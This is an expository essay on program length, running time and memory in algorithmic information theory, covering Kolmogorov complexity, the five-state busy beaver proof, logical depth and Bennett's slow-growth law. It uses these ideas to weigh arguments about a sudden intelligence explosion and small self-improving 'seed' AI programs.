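# How limits on time and memory constrain what simple programs can do

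## Program length, running time and memory

Every computer program has a length, a running time and a memory requirement. People often confuse the three, but a program's length does not determine its running time, and even a one-line program can run for longer than the age of the universe. Two branches of theoretical computer science study these quantities. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a task needs. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, studies how short a description of a piece of data can be. People who debate the future of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both, usually to argue that a small program could, or could not, turn itself into a very capable one.

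### Turing machines

Both fields use an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. In the version in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), a Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank. A head scans one cell at a time, and a control unit is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the machine looks up a rule for its current state and the scanned symbol. The rule gives one action (write a 0, a 1 or a blank, or move left or right) and the next state. If no rule fits, the machine halts. No step is random, so the machine's configuration (its state, tape contents and head position) determines everything that happens afterwards.

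A machine's program length is the number of bits used to write down its finite table of rules. In Bédard's encoding, a machine with five states has at most 15 rules of 16 bits each, for a maximum of 240 bits plus a short header. More compact encodings of machines with only two symbols reduce this to a few dozen bits. The tape does not count towards program length, however much of it the machine fills.

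Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that when given the number of any other machine and an input, they do what that machine would do with that input. An ordinary computer would be universal too if its memory were unlimited. We can therefore keep the hardware fixed and compare programs.

### The shortest program for a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts, with unlimited time and memory. (Textbooks distinguish a "plain" and a "prefix" version, which for strings of a million bits differ by a few dozen bits.)

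A string of a million zeros has a tiny program, "print 0 a million times". A million decimal digits of pi show no useful pattern in their frequencies. Coding them one by one takes 4 bits each, coding them in blocks of three takes 10 bits a block, and no block size gets below about 3.32 bits a digit, or 3.32 million bits in all. But as Bédard points out, a sender could transmit a formula for pi instead and let the receiver's computer calculate the digits. Counting symbols doesn't reveal this kind of pattern, which Shen (2016) calls a non-statistical regularity in *Algorithmic information theory*.

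The coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c can be printed by a program more than c bits shorter than the string. With c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

K(x) depends on the choice of universal machine, but any two standard universal machines agree on it to within a fixed number of bits. For example, putting a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of a Python program turns it into a Lisp program, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the string. The extra bits hardly matter for strings of a million bits, but they matter a lot for programs of a few dozen bits, because the interpreter may be longer than the program. Saying that a program is 50 bits long therefore means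 little without naming the machine.

There is also no general method for computing K(x). Trying all the short programs does not work, because some never halt, and Turing proved that no program can always determine which.

### Adding a budget

K(x) does not measure the work of running the program. In the closing remarks of his 1965 paper, which Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) reprint in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Kolmogorov pointed out that an object can have a very short program and still take "unrealistically long computations" to recover. He proposed a second quantity, K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. As t grows, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x). He promised to study K^t(x) elsewhere but never published the study.

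The shortest program that prints a string within a time limit can be longer than the shortest program with no limit by almost the length of the string. Semenov and colleagues give the following argument. For any computable time limit on strings of n bits, however generous, a search can run every program shorter than n bits up to that limit and then print the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, that none of them printed. Such a string exists because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are n-bit strings. No program shorter than n bits can print this string within the limit. Without the limit, the search is itself a program that prints it, and that program has to contain little more than the number n, which takes about log n bits.

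The limit t covers only decompression, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) makes explicit. Finding the short program may take far longer than running it.

Leonid Levin's variant, Kt(x), combines program length and running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it by adding a program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, rounded up, and taking the smallest such sum over all programs that print x. Each doubling of the running time therefore adds one bit to a program's sum.

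*Improving the Space-Bounded Version of Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem via "Naive" Derandomization* (2010) limits both time and memory by defining the complexity of x as the length of the shortest program that produces x within t steps, using at most s cells of memory. A limit on time also limits memory, since a head that moves at most one cell per step cannot visit more than t+1 cells in t steps. A limit on memory restricts time much less, because a program can use the same few cells repeatedly.

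Time limits are harder to work with than memory limits. Running a program on a universal machine can multiply its running time by a factor of order log t, while moving a program to a machine with fewer tapes adds only about log s cells of memory, according to *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* (2020). Theorems about K^t also tend to depend on the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

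The table compares the three strings. The program lengths are rough figures for an ordinary programming language. Pi appears twice because two programs for it behave very differently.

| String and program | Written out | Program length | Steps to print | Length plus log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | 1 million bits | about 100 bits | about 1 million | about 120 bits |
| A million coin flips | 1 million bits | about 1 million bits | about 1 million | about 1 million bits |
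| A million digits of pi, slow series | 3.3 million bits | hundreds of bits | more than 10^1,000,000 | about 3.3 million bits |
| A million digits of pi, fast series | 3.3 million bits | about 1,000 bits | about 10^12 | about 1,040 bits |

Bédard uses the slow series pi = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). He is interested in what is computable at all, so he reasonably sets running time aside. But the error after N terms is about 1/N, so each further digit takes ten times as many terms, and a million digits take about 10^1,000,000 terms, which no physical computer will ever finish. John Machin's formula of 1706 is slightly longer to write down but gains about 1.4 digits per term. A million digits then take about 700,000 terms, each requiring a division on a million-digit number, which a laptop can do. Levin's sum, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, is about as large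 for the slow program as for one that contains all the digits written out.

### Five meanings of "complex behaviour"

When someone says that a short program behaves in a complex way, they may mean at least five things.

A program can run for a long time and still be easy to understand. For example, a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on never stops.

People who call a simple program's output random may mean that it is incompressible. Sequences of coin flips typically are incompressible, but a short program's output never is, at least when K(x) is the measure, because the program is a compressed version of its output. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

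People who call a simple program's output complex often mean that it looks unpredictable to a bounded observer, one that must predict or test the data within fixed limits on time and memory. Unpredictability in this sense depends on the observer as well as the data. An observer who only counts how often each digit of pi appears will find no pattern, while one who has the formula and enough time to run it can predict every digit.

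Organisation is harder to define. Charles Bennett, a physicist whom Semenov and colleagues quote, counted a random sequence and a row of zeros as trivial, and the human body and the digits of pi as showing signs of a real history. His measure, logical depth, is the running time of the near-shortest programs that produce a string. In 1988, Moshe Koppel split the description of a string into a part for its structure and a part that picks out the particular string, and called the length of the structural part its "sophistication". Zeros and coin flips score low on both measures. But pi must also score low on Koppel's, because its whole description is short, so the two measures capture different properties. A more recent measure, epiplexity, is the length of the model that best compresses the data for an observer with a given time budget.

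Finally, they may mean that the program performs well at tasks. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which the economist Robin Hanson takes "smarter" to mean better at a wide range of mental tasks "given fixed resources". The resources have to be fixed because otherwise any program would look smarter on a bigger computer.

A program can run for a long time, or produce output that is incompressible, unpredictable-looking or organised, without performing well. These properties describe a single run or its output, sometimes relative to an observer. Performance depends on what a program does with many different inputs, judged against a standard for what counts as a good answer. The pi program, for example, runs for a long time, produces digits that look random to a test that counts how often each one appears, and is deep by Bennett's definition,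 but it cannot play noughts and crosses.

### Good's argument and the small seed

Claims about runaway AI are claims about performance. Most of them go back to an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. The core of the argument, which Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*, is that designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

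The argument implies that machines would improve without establishing how fast. A machine that can design a better successor may take a long time to design one that is only slightly better. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore restated the thesis as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its improved abilities to improve itself again. If the returns shrink fast enough, the process gradually stops. If they stay roughly constant, AI speeds up growth as a productive new industry might. An explosion requires returns that are both large and quick.

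Good's argument doesn't require a short program either. In a passage on the website organism.earth, he said the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", which suggests something big. The idea of starting with a small program comes from elsewhere. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts Turing's 1950 proposal to program a child's mind and then educate it, in the hope that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Much of what Turing's program ends up knowing would therefore come from its teachers. A seed AI, a term Yudkowsky coined, depends far more on its own work. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reaches or passes the human level. Yudkowsky himself, however, expected self-rewriting to help only once the program already had some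 general intelligence.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. His main evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in the genome. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system based on this core, and that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. He does not think such fast progress requires recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build a better AI, which then does the same.

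That is a decent argument about program length. The genome holds about 6 billion bits, so some program of roughly that size, running in a cell and then in a body, does lead to human intelligence. That upper bound is far larger than a few dozen bits. It also doesn't show how much time and memory the program needs, since a brain takes years to grow and learns from the world throughout. The gaming chip is a separate guess, based on opinions about what the brain computes. Hanson disagrees even about length, because he thinks that brains, like cities and economies, owe their abilities more to "a mass of capable detail" than to their architecture. If so, a capable program is long, and no team will find it through a single insight.

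### Sudden and unbounded

The word "explosion" covers two claims about a gain in capability: that it is sudden, meaning fast in calendar time, and that it is unbounded, meaning it has no ceiling.

Chalmers gives an example in which both speed and intelligence increase. AI designers double their own speed with every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level by then. Chalmers adds that physics rules this out, but he argues that a very fast rise could still happen before reaching a limit, because human brains are probably far below the physical limits.

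Hall's examples distinguish how fast a system learns from how much it can eventually learn. A human-level AI running on hardware a thousand times faster could read a book in a second, but the extra speed alone would not change what it could eventually learn. The gain would be sudden but bounded. Hall sees no apparent upper bound on what the scientific community can learn, though it has taken centuries to get this far. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also separates the question of whether AI progress will accelerate from the question of how far it can go before it meets physical limits.

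The two claims also need different evidence. A proof that no program can improve itself forever would not rule out a single enormous improvement, and progress could be very fast for several years even if it were about to reach a limit.

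## A five-state Turing machine with and without a memory limit

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run before it halts. His machines use only two symbols, 0 and 1, start in state A on an endless tape of 0s, and both write and move at every step. Many of them never halt. The busy beaver function, S(n), is the number of steps in the longest run of any n-state machine that does halt.

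The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting.

### The champion

This is the whole program:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
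|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | write 1 and halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

Each of the table's ten entries either halts the machine or specifies one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of five next states, which gives 21 possible values. That makes 21^10, or 16,679,880,978,201, possible tables. Since 2^44 is slightly larger, 44 bits are enough to identify any one of them. This doesn't include the simulator that runs the table, which is the same for every five-state machine.

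The run follows a simple pattern, though it looks chaotic step by step. Michael Buro worked out the pattern in 1990, and BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner* describes it. Every so often the tape holds one unbroken block of 1s, with the head on the 0 just to the left of the block and the machine in state A. The remainder when the block's length is divided by 3 determines what happens next.

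| Length of block | Steps taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3k | 5k² + 19k + 15 | a block of length 5k + 6 |
| 3k + 1 | 5k² + 25k + 27 | a block of length 5k + 9 |
| 3k + 2 | 6k + 12 | the machine halts |

The blank tape counts as a block of length 0. The lengths that follow are 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last of these is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine halts. The 15 stages take 47,176,870 steps in total, about 30 million of them in the second-to-last stage.

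The final tape reads 101, then 4,095 copies of 001, then a single 1. That is 12,289 cells, and 4,098 of them hold a 1, counting the one the machine writes as it halts. Both numbers match the maximums that Blanchard and colleagues give for the cells visited and the 1s left by any halting five-state machine.

The champion's long run is therefore partly luck. Each new block is about 5/3 as long as the last, and the run ends the first time a length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. If the remainders were random, only about one run in 200 would get this far. Michel (2013), in *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition*, found that many record-holding machines also repeatedly apply rules like the one in the Collatz problem, which asks whether halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with (3n + 1)/2 always leads to 1. Mathematicians understand such rules poorly, and no one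 knows whether the champion would halt from every starting tape.

### Proving that nothing runs longer

Running the champion proves only that S(5) is at least 47,176,870. To prove equality, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

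An online collaboration called bbchallenge, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022, succeeded. Most of its contributors had no academic post. In spring 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof).

The proof first cuts down the list of machines. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, then makes a separate copy of the table for each way to fill in that entry. This method counts tables as one if they differ only in entries the machine never reaches or in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

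The machines that halt are easy, because a computer can run them to the end. For the rest, the proof uses programs that the collaboration called deciders. To show that a machine never halts, most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, fits in 44 bits but runs for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a pattern that repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps, each time further along the tape. Nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine one step at a time, so Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki used a simulator that skips over predictable stretches.

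A laptop can check the Coq proof in about 45 minutes. A second version now exists in Lean, another proof assistant. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate all but two of the machines' proofs in July 2026, and the last two followed within two weeks.

### Six states

A sixth state raises the program length from 44 bits to 56, and the longest known run becomes too long to write in ordinary notation. Mathematicians write 10↑↑3 for 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine that mxdys found in June 2025, which halts after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps. The number of tens in this tower is itself a tower, and the number of tens in that second tower is a tower of eight tens. This run was still the record in November 2026. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that mxdys had set another record nine days before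 finding this machine, and that even the 2022 record had more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

The exact value of S(6) may remain unknown. At the end of October 2026, mxdys's list still had 1,303 undecided machines. One undecided six-state machine, Antihydra, starts from the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts only if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A rough estimate of the probability of that is about 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

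### Why no computable time limit is enough

A 44-bit program can take 47 million steps to finish, and a 56-bit program can take a number of steps written as an exponential tower of tens. No computable formula f(n), however large its values, gives every n-state machine that eventually halts enough time to finish.

Let S(n) be the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take on a blank tape before halting. If some computable function f(n) were always at least as large as S(n), anyone could find out whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for f(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. But Turing proved that no program can decide this for every machine. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this argument in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* to explain why S outgrows every computable sequence.

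That argument shows only that f must fail for some n. Michel states the stronger result that, for any computable f, S(n) is larger than f(n) for *every* n beyond some point. To see why, one can build a machine that writes n on its tape, computes f(n), and then counts up to f(n) before it halts. Writing n in binary takes roughly one state per digit, or about log n states, and the part that computes f and counts is the same size for every n. Once n is large enough, the whole machine has fewer than n states and runs for more than f(n) steps.

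Each value of S is still finite. Every five-state machine that ever halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, but no general method can work out the limit from the number of states. Knowing S(25), for example, would in principle let someone settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if the conjecture is false, so running it for S(25) steps would settle the question, though no physical computer could run it for that long.

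### Limiting the tape

All of this assumes an endless tape. With a finite one, a computable time limit does exist, and it takes one line to derive.

A machine with q states and a tape of s cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has at most q·s·2^s configurations, because there are q states, s head positions and 2^s possible tape contents. Each configuration determines the next, so a machine that repeats one will loop forever. A machine that halts must therefore do so within q·s·2^s steps.

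For five states and ten cells, the bound is 5 × 10 × 1,024 = 51,200 steps. Any five-state machine still running on ten cells after that many steps has repeated a configuration and will never halt. The same reasoning applies to any deterministic system with finitely many configurations, such as a cellular automaton with a finite grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule.

What the champion does on a short tape depends on what happens at the ends. On a plain strip of ten cells, it runs off the edge at step 34, even with the best choice of starting cell. Joining the ends into a ring gives the head somewhere to go, and makes the results more interesting:

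| Cells in the ring | Possible configurations | What the champion does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | is back at its starting configuration after 4 steps, so it loops forever |
| 3 | 120 | fills the ring with 1s in 3 steps, then circles forever |
| 10 | 51,200 | halts at step 37 |
| 12,288 | about 10^3,704 | fails to halt at step 47,176,870 and enters a loop of 32,768 steps |
| 12,289 | about 10^3,704 | halts at step 47,176,870, as on the endless tape |

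On a ten-cell tape, the first 33 steps are the same as on the endless tape. Then the head moves off the left end and arrives at the right end, where it reads a 1 instead of the 0 of an unvisited cell, and the machine halts three steps later.

The ring of 12,288 cells is only one cell short. On the endless tape, the champion's second-to-last step takes it onto a cell it has never visited, where it reads a 0 in state E and halts. On this ring, the same step takes it round to the other end of the pattern, where it reads a 1 and carries on. Once it erases that 1, the ring consists of 4,096 copies of 001. The machine changes every 001 to 111 in one lap, taking five steps for each, and changes them all back in the next, taking three steps for each. It repeats these two laps forever.

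A missing cell can therefore cut a run short or make it endless, but a small tape can't hold a very long run that eventually halts. The same bound also gives the minimum tape for a long run. Eighteen cells allow a five-state machine about 23.6 million configurations and 19 cells allow about 49.8 million, so no five-state machine could halt after 47,176,870 steps on fewer than 19 cells. The champion uses far more than that. In general, a run that halts needs at least roughly as many cells as the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps. For the six-state record, taking the logarithm only removes about one ten from a tower of tens whose height is itself too large to write out, so the run needs vastly more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe. The record belongs to a 56-bit program with an endless tape, and no physical computer could come close to completing the run.

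The bound also implies that the maximum memory used by halting n-state machines outgrows every computable function of n, just as their maximum running time does. If some computable function g(n) gave enough cells for every n-state machine that halts, then n·g(n)·2^g(n) would give enough steps, and no computable function can do that.

### Long runs on a modest tape

However, the bound doubles with every extra cell, and real programs can get close to it. The simplest example is a binary counter, which goes through all 2^s patterns of s cells before it runs out of room. Blanchard and colleagues found a variety of counters among the five-state machines, some working in base 2 and others in base 3 or base 3/2.

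With 100 cells, or 12.5 bytes of memory, a counter goes through about 1.3 × 10^30 values. At a billion values per second, that would take around 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Running a five-state machine on 100 cells for 5 × 100 × 2^100 steps would show whether it halts, but nobody can wait that long. A program with finite memory must eventually halt or repeat itself, but on any ordinary computer the time limit this guarantees is too long to be useful.

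The length of these runs doesn't make them useful. A high step count is also no evidence of the whole civilisations that Yudkowsky has imagined inside small machines. The champion takes an average of more than 3,800 steps per cell it visits, and leaves a row of 001s that a one-line program could print almost immediately.

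## Strings that a short program can produce only slowly

Unlike the champion's row of 001s, some strings can be printed by a short program only slowly. Every program that prints such a string quickly is almost as long as the string itself.

Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) proved in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* that, for every computable time limit, at least a fixed fraction of all highly compressible strings have no short program that produces them within that limit.

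### Crossing out what the quick programs print

The proof uses an exhaustive search, like the one that Semenov and colleagues used to show that K^t(x) can be far larger than K(x). For strings of 20 bits and a limit of a million steps, the search goes like this:

1. List every program shorter than 19 bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^18 = 524,287 of them, counting the empty program.
2. Run each one for at most a million steps.
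3. Whenever a program halts after printing exactly 20 bits, cross that string off a list of all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits.
4. Print the first string left on the list, in alphabetical order.

The search crosses out at most one string per program, so at least 524,289 remain and step 4 always has a string to print. No program shorter than 19 bits can print the chosen string within a million steps, because the search would have crossed it out. A program that never halts can't stall the search, because the search stops every run at that limit.

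The runs take up to 5.2 × 10^11 steps in total, or about nine minutes at a billion steps per second. The list needs one bit for each string, or 128 kilobytes in total. The time and memory required both double with every extra bit of string length.

The search is itself a program that prints the surviving string, and the argument works only if this program is shorter than the string. For a 20-bit string it isn't, because even a compact version would take hundreds of bits. Now suppose the string has 10,000 bits and the search takes 1,000 bits to write down, including the time limit. The search is then a tenth as long as its output, and no program shorter than 9,999 bits prints that output within the limit. But the search has to try about 10^3,010 programs, so no physical computer will ever finish it.

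The problem remains at higher limits. Raising the limit from a million steps to 10^100 may change which string the search picks, but it barely lengthens the search program, because 10^100 takes very few bits to write down.

### How many compressible strings are like this

To get from one string to many, Daylight and colleagues let the search print the second survivor, or the tenth, instead of the first.

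For a fixed number k, an n-bit string is highly compressible if some program of at most k·log n bits prints it when given n, however long that takes. For strings of a million bits and k = 50, that means a program of at most about 1,000 bits. Fewer than 2n^k programs have at most k·log n bits, so fewer than 2n^k n-bit strings are highly compressible.

To print survivor number m, a program must contain m itself and some number c of further bits for the search procedure and the time limit. If m takes at most k·log n − c bits, the whole program fits into k·log n bits, so its output is highly compressible. At least n^k/2^c values of m are that short, and each gives a different survivor. There are enough survivors for large n, since more than half of all 2^n strings survive. At most 2n^k strings are highly compressible, so at least a fraction 1/2^(c+1) of them have no program shorter than n − 1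 bits that meets the time limit.

The fraction is constant in the sense that it doesn't shrink as the strings get longer, but it may be tiny. If c is 200 bits, the proof guarantees only about 3 strings in 10^61. The true share could be much larger, though the proof gives no reason to think so.

Daylight and colleagues also prove that short programs can print at least a constant fraction of the highly compressible n-bit strings in a number of steps proportional to n. A program can do this by putting zeros in front of a short number m until the string is n bits long. So knowing that a string has a very short program isn't enough to tell whether any short program can print it in a reasonable time.

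According to the paper, the results also hold for limits on memory. The search then has to detect when a program is looping within its allotted cells and stop running it. It can do this by counting configurations, as with the five-state machine on a finite tape.

### An older result about infinite sequences

The forerunner of this theorem is a lemma that Janis Barzdins published in 1968. According to Daylight and colleagues, it is probably the first result about Kolmogorov complexity with limited resources. The lemma concerns sets whose members a program can list one by one, even if no program can tell when the list is complete. The set of programs that halt is an example.

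A string of n bits can record which of the first n programs halt, with a 1 for each that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. This string can be recovered from a description of about log n bits, which is enough to specify how many of the n programs halt. Someone who knows this number can run all n programs in parallel until that many have halted, then fill in 0s for the rest. The same method works for any set that a program can list, though the wait may exceed any computable limit.

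Barzdins proved that the wait is unavoidable for at least one such set. For this same set and every computable time limit t, there is a fraction c_t above zero, depending on t, such that any program that prints the first n answers within the limit must be at least c_t·n bits long.

Daylight and colleagues construct infinite sequences that are each hard to print within one chosen limit, but that can be computable. For any limit t, there are sequences that a single fixed program prints in full, but a program that meets the limit must be at least n/4 − log n bits long to print the first n bits. The construction repeats the crossing-out search each time the length doubles, and keeps only the continuations that survive. No computable sequence could be this hard to print under every limit, because the program that prints it meets some computable limit.

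### Charging for time

Levin's measure Kt(x), which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, treats these strings very differently from K(x). Set the limit in the crossing-out search at 2^n steps. Any program that prints the survivor within the limit is at least n − 1 bits long. Any slower program has more than n added to its sum for its running time. Either way, the sum comes to at least n − 1, about as much as for n coin flips. (Levin's universal search for solutions to problems is built on this same exchange rate between time and length.)

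Bennett's blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* argues for logical depth partly because depth sets no exchange rate between running time and program length. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is itself compressible by at least s bits.

A program that outputs x can be read as a possible explanation of how x came about. A program that could be 100 bits shorter contains 100 bits of unexplained assumptions, so it is about as believable as 100 coin tosses that all come up tails. If every fast program for x contains that many unexplained assumptions, x probably has a long history.

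| String | Its most plausible origin | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | a short loop | shallow |
| A million coin flips | a program that contains the flips and prints them | shallow |
| The champion's final tape | a short loop that prints 001 | shallow, despite the 47 million steps |
| The second million digits of pi | a formula for pi | possibly deep, but unproved |
| The output of Bennett's search for N = 10,000 | the search itself | at least 2^10,000 steps, with nearly 4,000 bits of significance |

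In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett says that the digits of pi have only "the possibility of being deep", because nobody has ruled out a short program that prints them much faster. The string in the last row comes from a variant of the crossing-out search. A string with no short, quick program may still have so many long, quick ones that a quick origin is plausible. Bennett's search therefore picks the first N-bit string that a random program has less than a 2^(−N/2) chance of printing in under 2^N steps. By construction, this string is 2^N-deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of significance, where c is the length of the search program. The table assumes that c is 1,000 bits.

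A depth means little without its significance level. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, proved that there are strings of every length for which allowing the program one more bit saves a number of steps that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. Depth also depends on the choice of machine. Bennett said that for the definition to work, a message should be longer than the programs that one simple universal computer needs to simulate another, which are typically a few thousand bits. Logical depth is therefore not a usable measure for a program of a few dozen bits.

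Limited memory also restricts depth. A system with N cells halts or repeats itself within roughly 2^N steps, so it can't produce anything much deeper than that. Nobody knows whether it can get near that depth, because a cleverer program might be able to predict the result of every long computation on a small memory in far fewer steps. This is the P versus PSPACE problem, which asks whether every problem solvable in modest memory is also solvable in modest time. Most complexity theorists suspect not, in which case some deep strings take a lot of time but little memory to produce. The problem also matters for theories of evolution. According to *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), a proof that depth can grow only slowly in all computable systems would suggest that deep strings can't be generated efficiently.

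### The slow-growth law

Under the slow-growth law, Bennett's main theorem about depth, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett adds in the abstract of his 1988 paper, which Bédard reprints, that a slow process can make a shallow object deep.

The proof joins two programs. Suppose x is shallow, so that some program p prints it within d steps and p is compressible by at most s bits. Let F be a program that turns x into y in t steps. Running p and then F prints y in about d + t steps. If y were much deeper than that, the joint program would have to be highly compressible. But a very short description of the joint program would also give a very short description of p, because we could unpack the joint program and cut off F. Since p is compressible by at most s bits, the joint program is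 compressible by at most s bits plus the length of F and a small constant.

For example, suppose p runs for a million steps and is compressible by at most 20 bits, while F is 300 bits long and also runs for a million steps. Then y has a program that takes about two million steps and is compressible by little more than 320 bits. So y can't be three million steps deep with 400 bits of significance.

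If the process is random, its coin flips become part of the joint program. The chance that the flips can be compressed by s bits or more is less than about 1 in 2^s, so they rarely weaken the argument.

A long F could contain a deep string and print it at once. The law therefore applies only to short processes, unless we count F as part of the starting material.

*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a compact proof for infinite sequences. It calls a sequence strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t, the gap between K^t and K for its first n bits grows without bound as n increases. Let m(x) be roughly 2^(−K(x)), which gives more weight to strings with shorter programs, and let p(x) be any computable way to share out a total weight of at most 1 among all strings. Equivalently, a sequence is strongly deep if, for every such p, the ratio m/p for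 its first n bits grows without bound.

Now suppose F turns each x into some y. Let q(y) be the sum of p(x) over all the x that F turns into y. Then consider these new weights:

p(x) · m(F(x)) / q(F(x))

For each y, the values of p(x) in the numerator add up to q(y), which cancels the denominator and leaves m(y). The new weights therefore add up to at most the total of m, which is at most 1. A program can also approximate them from below, and no weights with these two properties can exceed m by more than a constant factor. Therefore, m(F(x))/q(F(x)) is at most a constant times m(x)/p(x). If the ratio grows without bound for the output, it must also do so for the input, so a deep output requires a deep input.

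This version counts a process as "fast" if there is a computable limit on how much input it reads for each bit of output, even if it needs longer than the age of the universe. As a result, no computable sequence is strongly deep. A closed system, meaning a deterministic program that receives no input after it starts, can therefore never print a strongly deep sequence, even if it runs forever. Bienvenu and Porter prove that a program with access to coin flips succeeds with probability 0.

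If this limits what a program can achieve by itself, the limit is extremely high. Bennett's example of a strongly deep sequence is the list of which programs halt, and an AI system could outperform every human at every task without being able to produce that list.

### Versions with smaller budgets

Bennett's slow-growth law relies on shortest programs, which no general method can find. In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser instead used weaker machines to define depth in two new ways, and proved a slow-growth law for each.

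Doty and Moser's first definition uses finite-state machines, which read their input once and have no memory apart from their current state. A sequence is finite-state deep if, for any machine, however large, a larger one can reproduce long initial stretches of the sequence from an input that is shorter than the first machine needs by at least a fixed fraction of the stretch's length. To build such a sequence, they repeatedly choose a block that machines of a given size can't compress much, and copy it until the copies are 12 times as long as everything before them. A larger machine with the block built in can print a whole copy for each bit it reads. The slow-growth law for this definition covers only finite-state processes that lose no information, meaning that the output and final state together determine the input.

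The second definition is about predicting the answers to a yes-or-no question asked of every string, such as whether the string is a prime number in binary. A predictor gives a probability for each answer without seeing the earlier ones. The sequence of answers is polynomial-time deep if, for every polynomial-time predictor, another polynomial-time predictor does better by a factor that keeps growing. Under this definition, the law covers fast translations of one question into another, provided they keep the strings in order and lengthen them by at most a constant factor.

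*On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) proves another such law for a different kind of polynomial-time depth. It also has to restrict what counts as a simple process, to match its weaker compressors. Doty and Moser note that some earlier polynomial-time versions of depth don't obey such a law.

### What the law implies about sudden gains

In *Organized Complexity*, Delahaye and Vidal (2016) apply the slow-growth law to the history of the universe. They take it to mean that the depth of an evolving system cannot rise suddenly, and connect this with the intuition that new structures take time to appear in biology, culture and technology. If they were right about technology, the law would be a mathematical reason to doubt that AI capability could rise suddenly.

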